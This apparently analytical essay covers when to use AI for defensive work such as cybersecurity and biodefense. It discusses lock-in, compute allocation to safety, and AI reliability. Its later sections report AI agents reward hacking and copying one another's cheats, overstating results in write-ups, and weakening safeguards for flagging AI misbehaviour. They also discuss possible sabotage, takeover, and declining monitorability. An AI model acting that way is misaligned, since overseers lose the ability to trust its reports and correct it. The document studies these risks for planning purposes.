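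Waiting for the 2028 design, which the example might seem to favor, leaves time for a careless company to sell a third, worse system to ten hospitals and take the market first. Forethought points out that lock-in can also help defenders, because later developers build on whatever foundations exist. An early design that is good enough and easy to improve may keep out a bad one. Forethought also gives reasons to doubt this, including that some technologies may win whatever anyone does and that competing with richer companies is expensive.

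### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change before its effects are known. By the time people can see the harm, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting to deploy it doesn't solve this problem, because most of the missing knowledge comes from use.

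The history of SHA-1 shows how long a correction can take. SHA-1 is a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, and software relied on it for decades to check digital signatures. It became a US standard in 1995, and a stronger replacement followed in 2002. In 2005, Chinese researchers showed how to find two files with the same fingerprint much faster than by trial and error, which meant that an attacker might one day pass off one file as another. In 2017, a team from Google and a Dutch research institute produced such a pair. In 2022, NIST gave US agencies until the end of 2030, which is 25 years after the first serious warning and 13 years after the demonstration, to stop using SHA-1 altogether.

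Replacing SHA-1 was hard because both sides of a connection had to change. A website that adopted the new method lost visitors whose old devices couldn't read it, so many websites waited for those devices to fall out of use. The mistake that made the change so hard was building products that could use only one fingerprint method and couldn't be updated to use another. SHA-1 itself wasn't a poor choice in 1995, and nobody would have been safer without digital signatures.

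### A failed method that did little damage

In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested two encryption methods designed to be quantum-safe to see how they would perform on the real internet, years before the official migration deadlines. One, SIKE, used small keys but needed a lot of computation. The other used larger keys and ran faster. SIKE turned out to be far weaker than SHA-1, but its failure did the companies very little harm.

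Each connection combined the new method with X25519, an established way for a browser and a website to agree on a secret key, so an attacker would have had to break both. According to ImperialViolet's *Real-world measurements of structured-lattices and supersingular isogenies in TLS* (2019), Google ran the test in Chrome's Dev and Canary channels, early versions people install to try new features, while Cloudflare ran the servers.

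*The TLS Post-Quantum Experiment*, Plushcap's summary of Cloudflare's results, reports that the faster method did better than SIKE on most connections despite its larger keys, but that SIKE did better on the slowest connections for some devices. Laboratory measurements alone would not have shown which method was better in practice, because that depends on the networks and devices people have.

In July 2022, just after SIKE reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on it that needed no quantum computer. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that the attack broke the version from the 2019 test in less than an hour on a single processor core, and the strongest version in about 20 hours. NIST then decided not to standardize SIKE, according to Communications of the ACM.

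Anyone who had recorded connections from the test could now remove the SIKE layer, but X25519 still protected the contents. If the companies had relied on SIKE alone, an attacker could have read everything. The recorded connections did lose their protection against a future quantum computer, which could break X25519, but those users were no worse off than if the test had never happened. The companies kept what they had learned about key size and speed, and because the test ran in software that Google could update, there was no installed equipment to replace.

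Pairing the methods means doing two calculations and sending the data for both on every connection, and developers have to maintain both methods. The added burden is small for a browser but larger for a cheap sensor.

### Keeping a design replaceable

A team can learn from early use and still change its design later if it decides in advance how it will replace each part. The simplest step is to put the AI model behind a stable interface, a fixed way for the rest of the system to send it work. In Chin and colleagues' framework, each component requests a model by a general name, and the operator edits one file to choose which model that name refers to. Somebody has to build and maintain this layer, and it handles only the cases its designers expected. The framework works with the more than 1,000 projects that already use Google's OSS-Fuzz testing format, but other projects need extra work first.

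Atlantis's results suggest making the steps around the model replaceable as well. As with its data, the team could test each new model with and without each special instruction or fixed step, and delete those that no longer help. This takes computing time and test cases the team trusts. The interface can also cause lock-in once many tools depend on it, which is a good reason to keep it small. In Chin and colleagues' framework, for example, the build script for the simplest component has two working lines.

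Exportable data lets a team change suppliers and find out afterwards what went wrong. *SoK* usually couldn't explain why a contest system had missed a particular flaw, because teams had uploaded only some of their logs to avoid slowing their systems down. More complete records would also have needed more storage. In a defensive project, such records create a security risk, since attackers would want to steal a list of unrepaired flaws in a convenient format.

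An end date forces a decision that people would otherwise put off, but it can leave users without a working system. The contest's cloud environment closed on schedule, before most of the systems could run anywhere else. A hospital may reasonably refuse to install a defense that will stop working in two years. A safer plan would end new installations on a fixed date but keep supporting existing users until a replacement works. The old system might then linger, as SHA-1 did. NIST wanted US agencies to stop using it for new signatures after 2010, then gave them until the end of 2013.

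Planned reviews are most useful before many people depend on a design. In the hospital example, switching designs loses 1 point after four purchases and 28 after ten, so the team should schedule its review by the number of users rather than by date. It might let three hospitals install the system, then pause sales until it has compared the alternatives. The pause leaves other hospitals unprotected for longer and may give a competitor the lead.

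Reviews also make funding less certain for the people doing the work. When ARIA dropped its specialized AI, the applicants had already spent months preparing for a project that never began. If that happens often, good teams may stop applying or ask for more money up front to cover the risk.

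## Will enough AI labor be available for defense later?

A replaceable design is useful only if the team can get stronger AI to build the replacement. Most of the calculations so far assumed that anyone can buy the best AI labor as soon as it exists. That is roughly true of most models today, but AI labor may be hardest to get when it is most useful, because many other people will want it then.

### Cotra's plan for crunch time

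Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the foundation Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that crunch time might by default last only about 12 months before AI becomes too powerful to control. During that time, almost all AI labor would go into making better AI and more chips. She wants people to move much of it to protective work, such as alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), repairing software, preparing for pandemics and helping governments reach agreements.

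The plan is compatible with a pause in AI development. Cotra describes a range of options, from the default, where nearly 100 percent of AI labor goes into improving AI, to a full pause, where none does. She would much rather stretch the 12 months to ten years or more, and people would use the extra time for the protective work.

For the plan to work, people have to notice that crunch time has begun, and it has to last at least six months to a year. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within weeks, nobody could respond in time. AI during crunch time might also be excellent at AI research but poor at everything else. As a partial solution, Cotra proposes directing some of that research toward the missing skills, for example by training a model that is good at biodefense.

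She thinks the plan would most likely fail because companies don't redirect enough labor. In her hypothetical example, a company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very capable people puts only 100 of them on safety. That might still be more than the company's human safety staff, but it would be one worker in a thousand while the others were rapidly making AI more powerful. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, notes in his summary that no company has said what fraction of its AI labor it would redirect.

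### Who else wants AI labor?

AI companies' own researchers already use a lot of AI labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. For each day of human work, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that the median had risen to $2,400 a day, which would come to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* analyzes the same trend for Epoch AI. Use can't keep doubling every month for long without taking chips from something else, but a defender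 who wants AI labor next year will be competing with these researchers for it.

Cotra expects companies to use much of their AI labor to make ordinary products, because people pay for those and society has never spent much of its income on biodefense or moral philosophy. She also mentions a more sinister possibility, in which a company keeps its AI labor for itself to gain enough power to challenge a government.

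Governments may buy defenses and also compete with defenders for AI labor. An intelligence agency might want a model to break into foreign systems while a hospital wants the same model to protect its own systems. A government can also pass a law that puts its own needs first, which a foundation can't do.

Defensive projects also compete with one another. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in August that new monitoring of its own models added about 20 percent to its computing needs. That work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't fix other people's software or design vaccines. A company could therefore keep its promise to spend more on safety by putting all of that money into alignment and monitoring, with none left for cybersecurity or biodefense elsewhere.

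### What an outsider has to pay

A developer that sells an hour of a chip's time gives up the best other use of that hour. Economists call the value of that use the opportunity cost, and the developer has little reason to sell for less. Suppose an hour costs $3 to run, another customer would pay $10 for it, and the developer expects $25 worth of progress from using it for research. A defender then has to offer at least $25, even if the running cost falls to $1.

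This matters only while chips are scarce, and a November overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, customers and internal use. Gan also finds that, in one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on computing was for uses other than serving paying customers. If that is typical, an outside defender has to compete with other customers for the remaining 27 percent or less.

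Using chip time for research may also be getting more valuable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent group's estimate that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago. If each chip now produces more progress, Anthropic gives up more when it sells chip time instead of using it for research. But if the speed-up came mainly from having more chips, each chip may be worth no more to research than before.

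A rule that only limits dangerous research may release very little computing for defense. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking ability. According to the company's records, the computing it gave to one kind of training on those models fell by 59 percent over the next week, but the same kind of training on other models expanded enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI concludes that when new controls block one use of computing, researchers will find another.

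### Cheaper tasks but less defense

AI labor can get cheaper while defense receives less of it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips in 2027 and reserves a tenth of them for defensive work. By 2028 it has twice as many chips, and each task needs only a quarter as much chip time. But chip time has become two and a half times as valuable because the developer's researchers can do more with it, and the developer cuts the defensive share to 1 percent. The 200 chips left for defense can do only as much work as 800 could in 2027, a fifth less than the original 1,000 did.

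| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Chip-days per task | 10 | 2.5 |
| Price of a chip-day | $100 | $250 |
| Price of a task | $1,000 | $625 |
| Chips reserved for defense | 1,000 | 200 |
| Defensive tasks per day | 100 | 80 |
| Other tasks per day | 900 | 7,920 |

Each task takes over a third less labor, yet the company completes a fifth fewer defensive tasks because it has greatly cut the share of its labor that goes to defense. Its total capacity grew eightfold, so defense gets less labor only if that share falls from 10 percent to below 1.25 percent. With a smaller cut, defense would get more labor than before but might still fall behind, since the company's other tasks could include building models that create new dangers.

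For outside buyers, better AI makes tasks cheaper only if the chip time per task falls faster than the price of chip time rises. A foundation that spends $50,000 a day would get 50 tasks a day in 2027 and 80 in 2028 if the price of a chip-day stayed the same and the company was still willing to sell. If the price rose to $600 by 2028, each task would cost $1,500 and the foundation would get only 33 a day.

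### Will competition keep strong models on sale?

Cotra expects strong models to be for sale to anyone who can afford them at the start of crunch time. She thinks the leading companies will probably be within about a month of one another. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose sales to its rivals, and its investors would object.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports this view. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly, and open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, have been only months behind closed ones. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. For jobs that existing models can do, such as searching a library for common flaws, defenders probably have little reason to fear a shortage of suitable models.

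Defenders who need the newest model have more reason to worry about access. Anthropic already limits Mythos 5.2 to approved organizations, and OpenAI's researchers were experimenting with Astra models in July while the company was still preparing its latest models for release. A company's own staff can therefore have newer models than outsiders do, even if the company doesn't want to keep its model secret.

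Cotra is much less sure what would happen later in crunch time, because accelerating progress can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a company's AI doubles in ability after four months, again after two more, and again after one more. A rival follows the same path two months behind. At month 4, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. By month 7, it is about 2.8 times as capable, though the rival is still two months behind. If every doubling had taken four months, the ratio would have stayed at about 1.4. As the ratio grows, the leader has less to fear from competitors and more to gain from keeping its model and chips for itself.

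So competition is most reassuring for ordinary defensive work before and at the start of crunch time. It is least reassuring in the situation Cotra's plan is meant for, when a few months could decide the outcome and a slightly older model might not be good enough.

### Promises of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to the promised share.

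The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it excluded any computing OpenAI bought later. If the company's computing had doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5 percent of the total by mid-2026. A promise meant to last through crunch time should therefore be a share of whatever computing the company has at the time.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research and development during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development takes between half and three-quarters of all Anthropic's computing, safety gets 3 to 4.5 percent of the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks its use of computing and says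 that outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

This 6 percent is far more than Cotra's one in a thousand, but it comes from only one week, and the share may be hardest to protect during crunch time. Anthropic hasn't promised to keep it at 6 percent, and says its figures would change if companies coordinated to slow down.

In November, LessWrong user ptd was still asking companies to commit 25 percent of their computing to safety once AI reaches 205 on Epoch's capabilities index, and more after that (*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index. Because the commitment depends on capability rather than a date, it would take effect sooner if AI improves faster than expected.

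The trigger may still come too late. The proposal cites an estimate that AI will outperform the best human experts at 210 points, and a rough rule that five points equal one doubling of the time horizon. At METR's latest rate, companies would not reach 25 percent until less than four months before AI reached that level. ptd admits that the proposal would commit companies to much less than other plans would, but defends it as something they might accept.

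### Raising the share in steps

Cotra also wants companies to put a growing share of their internal AI use into safety as their models improve, because large companies find sudden changes difficult and would otherwise have to make an enormous jump during crunch time. She would also like them to report how they divide human and AI labor between safety and making AI more capable.

Gan's model can be used to estimate how much one of these steps might slow research on making AI more capable. It assumes that a company puts 50 percent of its computing into this capabilities research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. In the model, the speed of capabilities research rises with the square root of its computing, so halving the computing slows the research by only 29 percent. Moving ten percentage points from capabilities research to safety would triple the safety share and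 slow capabilities research by about 11 percent.

That seems a small sacrifice, but it could be too much for one company acting alone. If research otherwise went at a steady pace, a year's worth would take about six weeks longer, and the company would fall behind rivals that Cotra expects to be only a month behind it. If every company took the same step, none would fall behind the others.

The computing could come from customers instead. Gan finds that this is better when customers would benefit greatly from research finishing sooner, because taking chips from research delays those benefits. Taking chips from research becomes better when research already uses most of the company's chips, since each one then adds less speed. In the basic version of the model, extra safety work using computing taken from customers lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25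 percent to 14 percent if the danger was smaller to begin with. These figures depend on assumed risks and an assumed benefit of safety work, so they are better for comparing policies than for prediction.

Gan also finds that safety should get more computing relative to customers early in the period, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger. This could be an argument against starting with a small share for safety. But the result may not hold if safety work quickly becomes more productive, as people who want to wait for stronger AI expect.

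### Could a law set the share?

A law could make every company take the same step at once. Cotra points out that a private agreement to spend, say, half of all computing on safety might break antitrust law. She also doubts that a share required by law would be easy to enforce. Regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research and send inspectors who understood the work well enough to check it, and she thinks governments don't have enough people who could do this.

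In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to measure how AI companies divide their compute between safety and capability research. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and what code or model it used. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research, which removes one easy way to cheat.

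Dean and Larsen admit that companies could still mislabel jobs or use chips outside the system. They don't think the basic method could verify a slowdown, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points, an audit could confirm that a company had cut capability research from 66 percent of its computing to 20, as in their example, but couldn't reliably confirm that it had raised its safety share from 5 percent to 10.

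In the same example, a company that has slowed its AI research uses 51 percent of its computing to serve customers. That slowdown would make more AI labor available to outside defenders, but they would still have to pay for it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would place evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of progress. Those evaluators could provide some of the expertise that Cotra thinks regulators lack. Chips freed by a slowdown tend to move to the next most useful research, so a law meant to help defense would also have to control where they go.

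### Buying chips, shares or access in advance

A foundation can prepare without waiting for companies or governments to act. Cotra's most direct suggestion is to buy chips, rent them to businesses in ordinary times, and take them back for defensive work during crunch time. Unless the foundation had made a deal with a leading developer, it would have to run an open-weight model on them. The chips would also become more outdated each year.

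A simpler hedge is to own shares that should rise when computing becomes expensive, such as Nvidia's. The next table shows how much computing a fund could buy, compared with today, if its shares moved exactly in line with the price of computing and the rest of its money earned nothing.

| Price of computing | No shares | Half in shares | All in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 33% | 67% | 100% |
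| Halves | 200% | 150% | 100% |

The shares protect the fund against a price rise, but the fund gains less if computing gets cheaper. Real shares would follow the price of computing much less closely. Nvidia's shares could rise while the price of computing fell if the company sold far more chips. They could also crash during a political crisis, just when the fund needed the money. Even with enough money, the fund can't buy a model that its developer refuses to sell.

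A contract for access would deal with that refusal more directly. A foundation could pay now for the right to a fixed amount of work in 2029 from a company's best model, including any model the company uses only internally. The company might still break the contract if the computing power became worth more than the damages it would owe, and a government could forbid the sale. The contract would also have to clearly define the company's best model, which is difficult when a company has several models with different strengths.

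A public computing reserve could help defenders who have neither money nor contracts. Scientists could use it in ordinary years, and defensive work would take priority in an emergency. Nvidia has made a related offer in Britain, promising safety researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). At about $50 million a year, that would cover roughly 83 researchers using AI at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher in November. This is a useful start for a small field, but it would soon cover far fewer researchers if their use also began to double every month. Computing alone also wouldn't give them access to unreleased models.

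Coefficient Giving had begun paying for its grantees' AI subscriptions and computing credits by the time of Cotra's interview, but more than 80 percent of its grant money still went to salaries. She thinks most of the grant money may eventually go to AI labor, and suggests tracking that spending separately to see whether it is growing fast enough.

Even a foundation with billions of dollars and a willing seller might be too slow to buy AI labor. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a typical grant began with a fairly junior employee and passed through two to four levels of approval, which wouldn't suit a billion-dollar purchase. The foundation would need a different process, and she didn't know what that would be. If agreeing on one took the first six months of crunch time, half of her 12-month period would be gone.

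## Can stronger AI be relied on to do the defensive work?

A foundation that buys plenty of AI labor in 2029 could still end up with poor defenses. The AI might write excellent software but be mediocre at planning a vaccination campaign. Or it might be able to plan the campaign well but cut corners or mislead people without anyone noticing. More training might fix a lack of skill, but making an untrustworthy AI more skillful would make the problem worse.

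### Strong in the wrong areas

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that "unlucky orderings of capabilities" could ruin the plan to use AI for defense during crunch time. In the extreme case, AI would only be good at helping later models learn more efficiently. People would know crunch time had begun, and might have six months or a year of it, but their AI would not help with biodefense, policy or negotiation.

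Rob Wiblin objected that such a narrow AI couldn't do much harm either. Cotra answered that such an AI might stumble on a training method that quickly produces a general and very powerful AI, leaving almost no time in which AI was useful but still controllable. Wiblin suggested that things could also go badly if a model that designs viruses arrives before any model with enough knowledge of medicine and society to plan countermeasures.

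Cotra expects AI to be weaker at jobs less like programming and machine-learning research. It has already helped her friends in that field much more than it has helped her with grant decisions and emails. She thinks faster feedback explains much of the difference. A developer can see within seconds whether a program runs, and can train a model on millions of such results, but it takes a year to find out whether a one-year plan worked. Readers can rate a written plan immediately, so AI may learn to write plans that people like long before it can manage the thousands of people and robots needed to carry one out.

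Her answer is to train models in the skills they lack. This depends on AI being good at AI research, which is true by definition in crunch time. She also thinks much alignment research is similar enough to ordinary machine-learning research that AI can help with it from the start.

This answer is more convincing for skills that people can test on a computer. Suppose each round of training a biodefense model depends on a four-month laboratory experiment. A 12-month crunch time would then allow only three rounds, however good the AI was at training models. Cotra accepts that for many defenses, people should specialize now in the work AI is likely to find hardest. Her main example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time and may not get much easier by the time AI is dangerous.

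### Uneven results in 2026

The AI agents that OpenAI's researchers use succeed much more often at some tasks than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for August 1 to October 18. Agents succeeded without human help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time when writing code for running finished models. If success at one task is independent of success at the other, agents would complete a project that needs one task of each kind without help about 20 percent of the time.

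The agents are improving quickly. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

OpenAI staff who use these agents still criticize their research decisions, according to interviews relayed in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas that OpenAI had sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

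Two other projects tested whether agents could do original research from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method, and they ran experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results.

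In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less clearly defined task. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI credits, additional computing power and web access. Those researchers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

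The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of their AI credits unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

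This is early evidence, because it comes from only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them. They hadn't yet tested Fable 5.

AI did far better in mathematics that autumn. On October 6, OpenAI published results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that one result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems.

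People still had to find the mistakes in ordinary manuscripts. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. A proof checker would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, so the faulty argument had presumably not been run through one.

Part of the contrast may come from the models, since OpenAI used an internal model for the mathematics while the research tests used public ones. A good check, such as an objective score, guarantees that people will learn quickly when the AI has failed, but it doesn't guarantee success. Epoch AI could measure exactly how well the agents' training methods worked, and the agents still did badly. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete on another research task with a measurable score and found that none invented a fundamentally new method.

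These results make it risky to plan around AI's average progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the Kirgis experiment, warns that the slowest part of a job limits the whole job, much as fixed time does. A team that plans to wait should therefore try each new model on samples of its own work, especially the parts that current models do worst.

### Able but untrustworthy

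Wiblin suggested that asking a possibly misaligned AI to solve alignment is the worst use of it, and that other defensive work is safer. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do biodefense badly too. It would also have a reason to sabotage tools that help people reason, because people who think more clearly might discover that it was misaligned.

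She thinks people will probably start crunch time without knowing whether they can trust their AI. Checking everything it does will slow them down, but if they check less, they may hand it enough power to take over. She hopes researchers can combine several ways of understanding and restraining AI until they have good reason to rely on its work.

Supervising AI agents may be getting harder. The UK's AISI tests leading models before release and tracks the properties that let a monitor catch an agent misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A team that waits for a stronger model may therefore get one that does better work but is harder to supervise.

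The finding matters less when the team can check the AI's output instead of monitoring the AI itself. A proof checker works just as well on proofs from an AI that nobody can monitor. Monitoring matters much more when an agent has access to live systems, because it could do damage before anyone inspects its work. EconoTimes also mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging bad behavior by AI.

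Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that AI agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. Writing code to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Among agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

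Later experiments showed that cheating also spreads by example. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and agents kept cheating on new tasks.

Faulty tests are common outside the laboratory too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. If a similar share of the library team's tests are faulty, hundreds of agents sharing one log could learn to satisfy the tests instead of repairing the flaws.

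Having several agents review the same work is also less useful if they copy one another's verdicts. Suppose three agents check each repair and each misses one bad repair in ten. Together they will miss only one in a thousand if they judge independently, but still one in ten if the second and third follow the first. The team can reduce copying by hiding each reviewer's verdict from the others, and can make shared mistakes less likely by using models from different companies, although models with similar training may still make the same mistakes.

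### When is it worth waiting for better AI?

Waiting for stronger AI saves the largest share of a job's cost when the work is cheap to check. As an example with invented costs, suppose two jobs each need $13,000 of AI labor today, and the price of that labor falls 13-fold in a year, as in Roodman's estimate. One job is a file parser with a machine-checked proof, which costs $2,000 to check, mostly to pay people to read the specification. The other is a plan for which drugs to stockpile, which needs $50,000 of expert review and laboratory tests.

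| Job | Total cost now | Total in a year | Total in a year if checking costs 30% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser with a proof | $15,000 | $3,000 | $3,600 |
| Drug stockpile plan | $63,000 | $51,000 | $66,000 |

Waiting a year cuts the parser's cost by 80 percent but the plan's by only 19 percent. If the newer model is harder to trust and its work needs 30 percent more checking, the plan costs more than it would have a year earlier. The wait could still be worthwhile if the stronger model produces a much better plan, but the team can count on that only if it can tell whether a plan is actually better or just better written.

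Some defensive work is easy to check only when the AI finds a problem. If a model reports a flaw in a software library and supplies a file that crashes it, a team can confirm the flaw in minutes, but the team has no equally quick way to check a report that no serious flaws remain. That report would look the same whether the model missed flaws through carelessness or dishonestly left them out.

The team can get some evidence of a model's reliability by planting flaws for it to find. If the team plants 44 flaws, a model that overlooks or hides one flaw in ten has only about a 1 percent chance of reporting them all. This test works only if the planted flaws resemble the real ones and the model can't tell that it is being tested, which may be harder to ensure with a stronger model.

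So the team has good reason to leave proofs and reproducible bug reports to later models. It has less reason to postpone work whose results it would have to take on trust, such as deciding which hospital systems can safely be disconnected during an attack. People who know the hospital could start on that now, with help from current AI.

### Should sensitive work go to a weaker model?

A weaker model may be easier to supervise, and people have had longer to learn how it behaves. It might suit jobs that take only modest skill but where a misbehaving AI could do great harm, such as handling a list of unpatched software flaws or deciding which updates a hospital installs automatically.

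There is a little evidence that skill and cheating can go together. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier. Fable 5 did best at the task and also did the most "specification gaming", which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. But a comparison of three models can't establish a general rule, and weaker models cheat too. The agents in Vaid's first experiment ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheap models that made Roodman's prices fall so fast, and 7 percent of those agents cheated.

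Weaker models also make more unintentional mistakes. Suppose a weaker model gets 200 of every 1,000 repairs wrong, a stronger one gets 50 wrong, and testing catches 90 percent of these mistakes. The weaker model then leaves 20 bad repairs and the stronger one leaves 5. Suppose also that the stronger model might plant flaws on purpose, that testing catches none of them, and that each does ten times as much harm as an unintentional mistake. The weaker model is then safer only if the stronger one would plant more than 1.5 flaws per 1,000 repairs.

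If testing catches only half of the honest mistakes, the weaker model leaves 100 bad repairs and the stronger one leaves 25. The stronger model would be the worse choice only if it planted more than 7.5 flaws per 1,000 repairs. A weaker model is therefore most attractive when tests reliably catch honest mistakes but would miss deliberate flaws. If the tests are poor, the weaker model's honest mistakes could easily do more damage than the sabotage the team fears.

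The team could also have the stronger model write the repairs and an older one review them, with people settling any disagreement. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says developers typically use one leading model to monitor another. An older reviewer may be easier to trust but less able to follow the work. At METR's latest rate, a year-old model has about a tenth of the time horizon of a new one. The team could ask the stronger model to submit its work in small steps that the older one can follow. This would use more computing time and wouldn't suit repairs that make sense only as a whole.

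## How should effort be divided when nobody knows the dates?

Planners don't know when the threat will arrive, so they can't count back from that date to find the latest safe start. Instead, they have to divide their effort among several possible dates. Giving each date a share that matches its probability may leave too little for the early ones.

### Why early dates deserve extra work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, responded to Toby Ord's essay on the timing of work. He pointed out that only the people working now can help if AI becomes dangerous early, whereas many more will have had time to prepare if it becomes dangerous late. An extra hour of work does more good in the early case because it adds to a smaller total.

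His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that case, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. One more hour then adds an amount proportional to 1/W, where W is all the work that people will have done by the deadline. This gives:

value of early work / value of late work = (P early / P late) × (R early / R late) × (W late / W early)

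P is the probability of each case, and R is how relevant today's work will be when the danger arrives.

Suppose a danger will arrive in either 2028 or 2034, and each date calls for different preparations. Suppose also that each doubling of work adds five percentage points to the chance of success, and that today's work is equally relevant to both dates.

| | Danger in 2028 | Danger in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
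| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Person-years that others will contribute | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gain from one more person-year, if this is the right date | 0.072 points | 0.0072 points |
| Gain after allowing for the probability | 0.0144 points | 0.0058 points |

Work to prepare for 2028 is 2.5 times as valuable as work to prepare for 2034, although 2034 is four times as likely. A fund that could pay for 300 person-years should put 180 of them into preparing for 2028. The total work for each date, including everyone else's, would then be proportional to that date's probability, with 280 person-years for 2028 and 1,120 for 2034. A fund that could pay for 150 person-years or fewer should spend them all on 2028.

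Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving soon, meaning within 20 years, with AI arriving later, meaning in the 50 years after that. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these makes work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later one. But combining the most extreme individual estimates gives anywhere from an eighth to 150 times.

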